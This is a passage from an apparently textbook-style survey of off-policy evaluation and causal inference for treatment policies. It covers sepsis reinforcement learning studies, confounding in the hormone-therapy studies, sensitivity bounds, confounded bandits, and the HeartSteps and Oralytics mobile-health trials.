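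Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the one-decision doubly robust estimator to long sequences. Let $\hat q(s,a)$ be the predicted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and let $\hat v(s)$ be its average over the policy's actions. Starting from zero after the last decision, the estimate for each patient works backwards:

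$$\hat V_t=\hat v(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The average of $\hat V_1$ over patients is the estimated value. With two decisions and no discounting, this is the formula for two-stage histories from the HIV section.

Suppose a patient faces two decisions, doctors toss a coin at each, and the model predicts a survival probability of 0.7 at the first decision and 0.6 at the second. If the doctors depart from the policy at the first decision, the patient contributes the model's first prediction, 0.7. If they depart at the second, she contributes $0.7+2(0.6-0.7)=0.5$, which reflects her worsened condition. If they follow the policy throughout and she survives, then $\hat V_2=0.6+2(1-0.6)=1.4$ and she contributes $\hat V_1=0.7+2(1.4-0.7)=2.1$. If she dies, she contributes −1.9. With the correct ratios, these values average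 out to the policy's value, although they are not themselves probabilities.

The predictions reduce the variance without removing its growth. When they are exactly right, the variance for $n$ patients is

$$\frac1n\Big(\operatorname{Var}[v(s_1)]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{2(t-1)}E[W_t^2\sigma_t^2]\Big),$$

where $W_t$ is the product of the ratios up to decision $t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of what happens next, given the state and action. In the coin-toss example $E[W_t^2]=2^t$, so the news from the last few decisions dominates the sum.

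Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, self-normalise the weights separately at each decision. This reduces the variance further but introduces a small-sample bias. They also propose a blend that relies on weights for the early decisions, where many patients still match the policy, and on a model for the later ones.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

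Fitted Q-evaluation does without the weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue described it in 2019, and it works like the backward regressions for treatment regimes, except that it pools the decisions from all time points. Given a policy $\pi$ and an initial guess $\hat q_0=0$, it repeatedly fits

$$\hat q_{k+1}=\arg\min_q\sum_{i,t}\Big(r_{it}+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{i,t+1})\,\hat q_k(s_{i,t+1},a')-q(s_{it},a_{it})\Big)^2.$$

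No future value is added after the final step. Each round carries the outcome back by one more decision, and the rounds stop when the predictions settle. The estimated value is the average of the last round's predictions over the patients' first states, with actions chosen by $\pi$.

The regression uses every recorded step, even if the rest of the patient's treatment was nothing like the policy, so the estimate is much less variable than a weighted one. But the regression must also predict what follows actions that doctors rarely took in a given state, and the next round uses those predictions as its targets. Errors in these predictions can make the estimate badly wrong even when its variance is low.

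### What the Markov assumption buys

Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the weight of a history with the weight of a state and action:

$$w_t(s,a)=\frac{P^{\pi}(s_t=s,a_t=a)}{P^{\text{data}}(s_t=s,a_t=a)}=E[W_t\mid s_t=s,a_t=a].$$

The second equality says that this weight is the average of the history weights of all patients who reach the same state and receive the same action. Under the Markov assumption, the route by which a patient reached a state doesn't matter, so nothing is lost by averaging. The doubly robust version is

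$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Big[w_t\big(r_t-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\big)+w_{t-1}\hat v(s_t)\Big],\qquad w_0=1.$$

Suppose each patient in the coin-toss example is either stable or unstable, and at least a quarter of patients are in each condition at every step. Then $w_t$ cannot exceed $1/(0.25\times0.5)=8$, however many decisions there are. The next table compares the standard errors for 17,083 patients and a policy with 80% survival, assuming that the predictions are correct and that information about survival arrives evenly over the 18 steps.

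| Estimator | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weighting whole histories | 350 |
| Doubly robust, weighting whole histories | 52 |
| Doubly robust, weighting states | below 1 |

The state weights have to be estimated. With 750 states and 25 actions, some state-action combinations are so rare that their weights are also large, but these weights do not multiply from one decision to the next.

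Kallus and Uehara also showed that without the Markov assumption, the variance of even the best possible estimator can grow exponentially with the horizon. The Markov assumption fails if patients in the same recorded state differ in ways that depend on their earlier treatment and affect their survival, as in the HIV example when the current CD4 count alone served as the state.

A regime with two stages can avoid this risk. If a coin toss decides the treatment at each stage, no weight exceeds 4, so the analyst can keep the full history. With 18 decisions and 25 possible actions at each, there are about $10^{25}$ possible treatment sequences, so the history has to be compressed. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their data only partly capture a patient's true condition. They supported the Markov assumption by showing that the time patients spent in each state followed the pattern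 it predicts. That check would not reveal whether patients in the same cluster had different prospects because of the fluids they had already received.

### When naive policies win

In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much the conclusions depend on the method of evaluation. They compared ten policies for sepsis using nine measures, 13 groups of patients and three definitions of the reward. Running each combination with five random seeds gave 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one imitated doctors. The other five were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum.

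The table shows some results for the whole test set. The reward is based on an early-warning score for deterioration, and values closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
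| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

According to the doubly robust estimate, giving every patient the maximum dose of both drugs is far better than what the doctors did and better than imitating them, which is not credible. The weighted estimates are less extreme but still rank random doses above the doctors' choices. Three very different policies (no drugs, alternating doses and one of the learned policies) had the same weighted value of −4.58, which would happen if one patient's history dominated all three estimates.

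Luo and colleagues found that their model of the doctors' behaviour made its largest errors where it predicted small propensities, which produce large weights. Recalibrating the model made the largest weights even larger. Their value predictions were also often wrong about whether a patient would die.

The ranking of the learned policies also changed with the reward. A deep Q-network won most often when the reward was based on the early-warning score, and conservative Q-learning won most often when it was based on survival alone. When the reward was based on organ failure, imitation beat every learned policy. Learned policies generally did better than naive ones in some of the other comparisons, so reinforcement learning may still be useful for sepsis. But the study shows that a high estimated value means little unless the same evaluation method gives low values to obviously bad policies.

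More recently, researchers have tried to improve the reward. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 to 5. They then trained a reward function to give higher totals to higher-graded courses. Using 25,370 intensive care stays, they found that the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on survival. The learned reward gives the algorithm more to learn from than a single outcome at the end, but the evidence for the policies is still retrospective.

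### Do the weighted groups look alike?

Epidemiologists often test their weights by checking covariate balance, which requires no outcome data. In the clinic with 200 patients, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients were severely ill. With the correct weights, severe cases make up half of each group. A remaining difference would suggest that the propensities were wrong.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis data. They fitted a model of the doctors' choices among the 25 actions, then compared patients who received different treatment sequences. On test data, weighting improved the balance only for the first two of 18 steps. When they considered fluids alone, with five actions, the balance improved for the first four steps. At later steps, some weights grew so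 large that the variance calculations exceeded what the computer could represent.

Spear and colleagues suggest that existing studies may be biased because of hidden confounding or a poor model of the doctors' behaviour. They say the studies could also be sound, with the check too noisy over a long horizon to show it. In either case, they conclude that the check gives no assurance that these studies are statistically reliable.

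They also show that the usual remedies for large weights are misleading here. With clipped or self-normalised weights, balance appeared better than without weighting at all 18 steps. But after many decisions nearly every clipped weight is at the cap, so nearly all patients count equally and the comparison is practically unweighted. Self-normalising has a similar effect once only one or two patients remain in each treatment sequence.

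A third explanation for the poor balance at later steps is that treatment changes the covariates. The derivation behind the check assumes that, after correct weighting, patients on different treatment sequences have the same average measurements at every step, but this holds only at the first decision. In the HIV example, the correct weights give a low CD4 count in half of the never-treated group and in none of the always-treated group, because the first treatment raised the count. These weights would fail the check even though they produce the right answer. A fairer check would compare patients who had the same treatment up to a given decision and differed only at that decision.

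Passing the check would not rule out hidden confounding either. A correct model of the doctors' choices given the recorded variables balances those variables even if the doctors also acted on something unrecorded.

### Changing the length of a step

A 4-hour step can obscure the order of events. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure may fall, a nurse may raise the vasopressor dose, and the pressure may recover. The average pressure for that step then includes the effect of the drug, so an analyst who uses it as the context for that dose is adjusting for a consequence of treatment. Shorter steps reduce this problem but create more decisions.

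In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They defined the action as the treatment given in the step after the measurements, so the context always preceded the action. They used a recurrent neural network to summarise each patient's history into a state, and limited the learning algorithm to actions that doctors took reasonably often. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the estimated values can be read as survival percentages and compared with the actual survival rate of 94.09%.

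| Step length | Effective sample size | Estimated survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% (93.5 to 97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2% (92.6 to 97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9% (92.5 to 96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1% (92.0 to 95.7) |

These results are for policies trained and tested with the same step length, on a test set of about 2,750 stays. As the steps get shorter, the effective sample size shrinks roughly in proportion. It would shrink much faster if Sun and Tang had not capped the weights, kept the policies partly random and rejected policies with very small effective sample sizes.

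They also tested each policy on records divided into steps of other lengths and concluded that policies trained with 1-hour and 2-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. The evidence for that ranking is weak. All four intervals in the table include the doctors' 94.09%, and the four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9% on the same 4-hour records. The study gives a good reason to stop treating 4 hours as the default, but it doesn't clearly show which step length should replace it.

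### When to add vasopressin

A narrower question makes the horizon less of a problem. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues asked only when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. The policy is a rule for starting treatment, like the CD4 thresholds for HIV. If the drug can be started once in any of 18 periods or not at all, there are only 19 possible treatment courses, compared with 262,144 when doctors can choose between two options in every period.

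A rule for when to start vasopressin was learned from 3,608 patients in California and tested on data that included 10,217 patients from other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, compared with 31% under their doctors' decisions, and they would have started it while on lower doses of norepinephrine. When the doctors' decision agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% interval 9% to 27%).

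This comparison adjusts for recorded differences between patients, but doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for starting or withholding the drug. Two randomised trials of vasopressin, published in 2008 and 2016, found no clear difference in mortality. Neither tested this rule, so they do not refute it, but their results make a trial of the rule more important. The rule is simple enough to test in a trial that assigns patients to either the rule or usual care.

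### A language model that proposes doses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) returned to the full problem with 25 actions. Its system, R-LLMC, uses a language model trained to imitate doctors. At each 4-hour step, the model takes the patient's measurements as text and assigns a probability to every action. The system draws eight candidate actions from these probabilities, and a separate network, trained on survival, estimates the long-term value of each. The system then removes candidates with unreliable estimates, unless all of them are unreliable, and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

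Off-policy evaluation requires the probability of each final choice, which free text from a language model does not supply. Here it has an exact formula. Rank all the actions in the order in which the system would prefer them. Let $F(a)$ be the total probability that the language model gives to action $a$ and everything ranked below it, and $F^-(a)$ the total for everything ranked below it. Then

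$$\pi(a)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8.$$

If the language model gives the top-ranked action a probability of 0.2, the system picks it with probability $1-0.8^8=0.83$. Selection can therefore move the policy far from the doctors' behaviour, but it can never choose an action that the language model gives zero probability.

On 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, with rewards of 1 for survival and −1 for death, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). The estimate from fitted Q-evaluation was also higher for R-LLMC, at 0.685 against 0.567. Taken literally, the doubly robust difference means about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 per 100 died.

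Diagnostics reported by Pei and colleagues show that little information supports this figure. By the end of the treatment sequences, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. They had to clip 47% of the ratios at individual decisions. The same method gave random treatment a value of −1.5, although no policy can score below −1. A simple numerical model trained to copy the doctors scored −0.48, although a good copy should score close to 0.667.

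The interval comes from resampling the 500 patients while holding all the fitted models fixed, so it does not reflect these problems. It leaves out the uncertainty in the models, and resampling cannot add patients who are missing from the data. The two evaluation methods also use the same value predictions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues limited the problem to vasopressors and blended each policy with the doctors' behaviour until the weights were acceptable. The estimated gain was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172). In further tests at the first hospital, the selection step worked about as well with a small numerical model as with the language model, so the estimated gain does not require a language model.

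Estimates like these can help researchers discard weak policies and choose which ones to test in a trial. They cannot show that patients would live longer, and Pei and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate changes in mortality. Pei and colleagues call for prospective evaluation before any clinical use, as Komorowski and colleagues did in 2018.

A trial would also measure how doctors respond to recommendations, which off-policy evaluation leaves out. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines this with critical care physicians and a grid of treatments whose quality experts had rated. It compares how often the physicians chose the best-rated treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the advice. The estimated value of a sepsis policy assumes that doctors always follow it, but a hospital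 that installed the system would get the results of the treatments its doctors chose after seeing the advice.

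## Hormone therapy: learning when the records omit a cause

Doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment may have distorted the sepsis estimates, but no trial tested the learned policies, so the size of any distortion is unknown. Researchers studied how hormone therapy after menopause affects the heart, first in observational records and then in a large trial, so the two sets of results can be compared.

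Women take estrogen, often with progestin, to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. Hormone therapy also seemed to protect the heart. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that, across more than 40 observational studies, the risk of coronary heart disease was 40–50% lower among women who had used hormones than among those who never had.

One source of this evidence was the Nurses' Health Study, which sent American nurses a questionnaire every two years. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996), in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, estimated that women taking estrogen with progestin had 0.39 times the risk of women who took no hormones. With longer follow-up and 70,533 women, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*,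 estimated a relative risk of 0.64 for the same combination and 0.61 for current users of any hormones.

Adjusting for more risk factors shrank the apparent benefit, which gave a reason to doubt it. With adjustment for age alone, the relative risk was 0.54. Adding smoking, weight and other risk factors raised it to 0.61, largely because hormone users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64. If the recorded advantages of hormone users explained part of the apparent benefit, unrecorded ones might explain more of it. Epidemiologists call this healthy-user bias.

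The Women's Health Initiative then randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen with progestin or to a placebo. According to *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), the monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years, because the breast cancer results had crossed a preset limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29, and the hormone group had 7 more cases per 10,000 women per year than the placebo group.

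### How much of the gap came from study design

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' records using target trial emulation, the approach that HIV researchers used for CD4 thresholds. They treated the records as a series of trials, each comparing women who started estrogen plus progestin with women who did not.

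| Study | Comparison | Relative risk or hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grodstein and colleagues, 1996 | Estrogen with progestin against no hormones | 0.39 (0.19–0.78) |
| Grodstein and colleagues, 2000 | Estrogen with progestin against never used | 0.64 (0.49–0.85) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | Assigned to hormones against placebo | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Hernán and colleagues, first two years | Started against did not start | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
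| Hernán and colleagues, whole follow-up | Started against did not start | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |

The apparent protection disappeared, although the nurses and their unrecorded habits were the same. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains why. In the trials, hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, and the hazard ratio fell later. The observational studies mostly started with women already taking hormones, who had come through the early period of higher risk. The 2000 analysis also classified each woman by her hormone use at the start of every two-year period, so a woman who started hormones after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next counted as a non-user.

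Age may explain some of the remaining difference. In the trial, the relative risk was 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) notes that most participants started hormones long after menopause, when their risk was already high.

Hidden causes may still have contributed, since the intervals for the trial and the reanalysis are wide. But the case gives reason not to assume that hidden causes explain every failed observational result.

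### Identical records from a useful drug and a useless one

In the clinic with 200 patients, 40% of severe patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The same results could occur even if the drug did nothing. Suppose that 36 of the 100 severe patients have strong hearts and recover with or without the drug, while the other 64 have weak hearts and never recover. The doctors notice which patients have strong hearts but don't record it. They treat 32 of the patients with strong hearts and 48 of those with weak hearts. Then 32 of the 80 treated patients recover, and 4 of the 20 untreated ones do, as in the clinic's table.

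A million more records from the same doctors would show the same 40% and 20%. The confidence interval would shrink around 20 percentage points whether the drug's true effect was 20 points or zero. A more flexible model would not help either, because both versions of the clinic produce the same distribution of data. To tell them apart, the clinic would have to record the heart condition or randomise some of the treatment.

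A policy learned with this error treats every severe patient, even with the earlier 15-point penalty for treatment. If the drug does nothing, the policy loses 15 points on each of them.

### Putting a limit on the hidden influence

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed, expresses this strength in odds, the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. Let $e$ be the propensity estimated from the recorded context, and $e^*$ the true propensity among people who also share the same potential outcome. The model assumes that

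$$\frac1G\;\le\;\frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;G .$$

With $G=1$ there is no hidden confounding. In the example with strong and weak hearts, the recorded odds of treatment are 4 to 1. The true odds are 8 to 1 for strong hearts and 3 to 1 for weak ones, so $G$ is 2.

The limit on the odds gives a limit on each person's inverse propensity weight $W=1/e$. Since $W-1=(1-e)/e$ is the inverse of the odds, the true weight lies between

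$$1+\frac{W-1}{G}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+G\,(W-1).$$

The lowest possible recovery rate in a group is the recovered patients' share of the total weight when each of them gets the smallest weight and every other patient gets the largest. For treated severe patients and $G=1.5$, this is $32\times1.167/(32\times1.167+48\times1.375)=0.36$. Reversing the weights gives the highest rate.

| Patients | Estimated weight | Possible weights | Possible recovery rate |
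|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 1.25 | 1.17 to 1.38 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Severe, untreated | 5 | 3.67 to 7 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Mild, treated | 5 | 3.67 to 7 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Mild, untreated | 1.25 | 1.17 to 1.38 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The drug's effect is therefore between about 0.04 and 0.32 for severe patients, and between 0 and about 0.17 for mild ones. If hidden confounding is no stronger than assumed, the drug is not harmful on average in either group, but it may have no average benefit for mild patients.

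These intervals are wider than they need to be. The 80 treated severe patients represent all 100 severe patients, so their true weights must add up to 100, but dividing by the total does not enforce this. Enforcing it narrows the intervals to 0.09–0.29 for severe patients and 0.05–0.15 for mild ones. The narrower intervals can affect decisions. If treatment is worthwhile only when its benefit exceeds 15 points, the original intervals don't show whether to treat either group, but the narrower interval for mild patients has an upper limit of 14.7 points, which is just too low to justify treating them.

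### A policy that is safe in the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, used these weights to learn a policy. They compare each candidate $\pi$ with a baseline $\pi_0$, usually current practice, and calculate how much worse than the baseline it could be:

$$\max_W\;\sum_a\frac{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i\,\big(\pi_0(a\mid X_i)-\pi(a\mid X_i)\big)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i}.$$

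The maximum is over all weights within the limits. It is easy to compute because, for each action, the worst weights give the largest allowed value to records whose contribution to the sum is above some cutoff and the smallest allowed value to those below it. The algorithm finds these weights, changes the policy slightly to reduce the worst-case loss, and repeats.

The baseline has a worst-case loss of zero, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen policy's estimated worst-case loss is at most zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the policy's true loss exceeds this estimate by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee requires a large enough $G$, which cannot be checked from the data.

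The choice of baseline affects the result, unlike in ordinary policy learning. With $G=2$, the simple intervals for both groups in the clinic include both harm and benefit, so a clinic that now treats nobody or everybody would continue to do so.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study alongside its trial. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. They used systolic blood pressure as the outcome, where lower is better, rather than heart disease. For treated women, they subtracted an artificial bonus to represent the other benefits of hormones. They varied this bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 and used "treat nobody" as the baseline.

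When the bonus was small, ordinary policy learning did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method avoided this harm by treating few women or none. With a bonus between about 0.7 and 1, ordinary learning still did harm, while the robust method improved on the baseline for moderate values of $G$, where it tended to treat younger women. With a larger bonus, treatment was good for most women, and ordinary learning did better because the robust method treated too few of them.

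To choose $G$, they left out each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. For variables other than strong predictors such as age, the odds changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A policy trained with $G=1.14$ remained safe in the worst case for values of $G$ up to 1.2. Someone who suspects a hidden cause as influential as age would need a larger $G$.

The case study is more useful for showing how the method behaves than for measuring its benefit. The evaluation formula assumes that exactly half the women received hormones, but the share was 50.2%. If the blood pressures were in their usual units, with an average near 130, this imbalance alone would make treating everybody look worse by $2\times0.004\times130\approx1$ point, about as much as the bonus. Self-normalising the weights would have removed the problem. The outcome was also partly artificial,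 so the study does not show whether the method would have prevented the mistake about heart disease.

### Bounds for a sequence, and what they are good for

An analyst who does not want to choose $G$ can use bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced, which assume nothing about hidden causes. If all 100 severe patients had received the drug, between 32 and 52 would have recovered, depending on what would have happened to the 20 who went without it. If none had received it, between 4 and 84 would have recovered. The drug's effect on the recovery rate is therefore between −0.52 and 0.48. For a yes-or-no outcome, this interval always has width 1 and includes zero.

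The bounds can be even wider for a treatment regime, because the records contain its outcome only for patients who happened to follow it throughout. If doctors choose the regime's action with probability 0.9 at each of 18 decisions, 15% of patients follow it to the end, and the bounds on survival are 85 percentage points wide. Even with a limit $G$ on the odds at every decision, the errors multiply, so with $G=1.5$ the weight of an 18-step history could be wrong by a factor of almost 1,500.

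Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, limit how long a hidden cause lasts instead of how strong it is. In their model, a hidden factor at each decision may affect both the treatment and the patient's next state, but it affects later stages only through that state. An example is a flare-up of symptoms that influences the doctor and the next measurement. If doctors choose the regime's action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p$, the lowest possible value is

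$$\underline V_t(s)=p\,E\big[\underline V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,a\big]+(1-p)\min_{s'}\underline V_{t+1}(s').$$

The first term uses the patients who received $a$. The second assumes everyone else would have moved to the worst state the analyst considers possible. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper bound. To choose a regime, the analyst works backwards from the last decision and picks the action with the highest lower bound at each one. Without hidden confounding, this method of choosing a regime becomes ordinary Q-learning, and the method of evaluating one becomes the g-formula.

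Alvarez and Ferrando prove that the bounds are sharp, which means no narrower interval is valid under the same assumptions. The assumptions exclude lasting hidden causes such as frailty or the weak hearts in the clinic. The calculation also treats the distribution of the data as known, so it leaves out sampling error.

Critics commonly object that bounds are often too wide to guide a choice. A doctor has to decide how to treat her patient, and she can't do that from an interval of −0.52 to 0.48. A worst-case rule does produce a decision, but it tends to preserve current practice, which may itself rest on poor evidence. Before 2002, doctors increasingly prescribed hormones to protect the heart. A robust method that used this practice as its baseline would not have recommended stopping it based on the observational records.

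The defence of these bounds is that a precise estimate from the same records would use no more information, and would depend on the assumption of no hidden causes without making that clear. The clinic also doesn't need to know the exact effect to make a decision. With $G=1.5$, the benefit for severe patients is uncertain by a factor of eight but still positive, so the clinic should treat them if the drug is free. Bounds are most useful when they settle the sign of an effect or show which question needs a trial.

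Bounds too wide to show which regime is best can still help an online learner. The learner's own data are free of hidden confounding, but if it starts with no information, many patients receive poor regimes while it learns. To shorten this phase, Zhang and Bareinboim derived bounds from confounded records in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2019). In *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2020), they tightened the bounds with a causal diagram, a graph of which variables affect which. Their algorithm considers only models of the disease that fit both the bounds and the new data. It follows the regime that is best under the most optimistic of these models.

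Each unknown probability distribution contributes to the regret bound a term that is, apart from logarithmic factors and constants,

$$\min\big\{\,wT,\;\sqrt{DT}\,\big\}.$$

Here $w$ is the width of the causal bounds, $T$ is the number of patients, and $D$ is the number of combinations of variables that the learner must distinguish. If $w$ is zero, the learner doesn't need to explore that part of the problem. Otherwise, the old records improve the guarantee only until $T$ reaches roughly $D/w^2$, so halving $w$ makes the improvement last for four times as many patients.

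In a simulation of lung cancer treatment with 2 million confounded records, the 2020 algorithm found the best regime almost immediately. The 2019 algorithm, which also used the records but had looser bounds, needed about 4,000 patients. The 2020 algorithm had the correct causal diagram in the simulation, which a real clinic might not have.

### Instruments and proxies

Extra variables can sometimes do more than bounds. An instrumental variable affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose the clinic sends a reminder about the drug to a random half of its severe patients. With the letter 60% take the drug and 38% recover, and without it 40% take the drug and 34% recover. The estimated effect is

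$$\frac{0.38-0.34}{0.60-0.40}=0.20.$$

This is the average effect among patients whose treatment the letter changed, provided that the letter didn't stop anyone from taking the drug. The effect may differ for patients who would always or never take the drug regardless of the letter, so a policy for all severe patients needs a further assumption or bounds. For sequences of decisions, Alvarez and Ferrando cite Chen and Zhang, who learn regimes with an instrument that varies over time, and Han, who uses yes-or-no instruments to rank regimes as far as the data allow. In both cases, the data only partly identify the effects.

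A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden cause, such as the result of an exercise test for the clinic's heart patients. Adjusting for one imperfect proxy usually removes only part of the bias. Using two proxies can in principle remove all of it, if the first has no effect of its own on the outcome, the treatment doesn't affect the second, and both carry enough information about the hidden cause.

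Proxies can also help a bandit learn faster. *Contextual Bandits with Latent Confounders* (Sen and colleagues, 2016) considers recommendation systems in which the observed context matters only because it reflects one of a few hidden types of user. With $L$ contexts, $K$ actions and $m$ types, the $L\times K$ table of average rewards is the product of an $L\times m$ table and an $m\times K$ table. For 1,000 contexts, 100 actions and 5 types, the learner estimates 5,500 numbers instead of 100,000.

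### When the agent's own inclination is evidence

Randomising removes the bias from hidden causes, but it can also discard useful information. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, illustrates this with a casino that has two slot machines. A player's natural choice of machine depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, and the four combinations are equally common. The casino knows how players choose and sets the chances of winning accordingly.

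| Situation | Natural choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. An inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. A standard bandit algorithm finds the same rate for both machines, so it never learns to prefer either.

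Players who do the opposite of what they feel like doing win 45% of the time. They don't need to know that they are drunk or that the lights matter, because their inclination already reflects both. To learn this, an algorithm must record which machine each player is about to choose before assigning him one.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, standard Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150. When Bareinboim and colleagues gave it the player's inclination as context, the regret fell to 11. Their version had a regret of 1, mainly because it also used records of ordinary play. Those records are confounded as evidence about the machines, but they correctly show what happens to players who follow their inclination. The algorithm therefore has to learn only what happens when players go against their inclination.

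Most of the improvement thus came from treating the inclination as additional context. A reinforcement learning system that overrides people or an older policy can collect the same information by logging their proposed action before choosing its own.

In medicine, the inclination is the treatment a doctor would have chosen. The doctor may have noticed something in the patient's appearance or voice that no database contains, and so can outperform even the best regime learned from a perfect SMART. But Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that once an algorithm makes every decision, doctors have little incentive to think about what they would prescribe. The inclinations they report may become unreliable, particularly if the algorithm keeps overruling them.

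They therefore propose regimes that follow the doctor at first and hand over to an algorithm at a time that depends on the patient. The algorithm also uses the doctor's earlier choices, including the first one it overrules. Never handing over gives the doctor's own practice, and handing over at the first decision can give the conventional optimal regime. Both are candidates, so the best candidate is at least as good as either. Learning this best regime from ordinary records still requires assumptions about hidden causes, and conventional SMARTs do not record what the doctor would have done. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore also describe modified trials that would record this.

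## Phone prompts for exercise and tooth brushing: learning while the trial runs

When a phone app randomly decides whether to send a prompt, no unrecorded factors influence the decision. The app can log the exact propensity of each prompt and randomize hundreds of times for the same person. It can also change the odds as results come in, so that people get fewer prompts that don't help them. Two research programmes, one on walking and one on tooth brushing, have done all of this in clinical trials.

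HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive people to walk. At five times a day chosen by the user, it may send an activity suggestion suited to the user's situation. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a first study, V1, which sent suggestions with fixed probabilities, and a second, V2, which uses an algorithm that learns. Oralytics gives dental patients an electric toothbrush with sensors and an app that may send a message before each brushing session. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, the messages offer prizes for the user or a charity, feedback on earlier brushing, and educational information. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how the Oralytics algorithm behaved in a trial that ran from September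 2023 to July 2024.

| | HeartSteps V1 | HeartSteps V2 | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 sedentary adults | 91 adults with mildly raised blood pressure | 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics |
| Days per person | 42 | 90 | 70 |
| Decisions per day | 5 | 5 | 2 |
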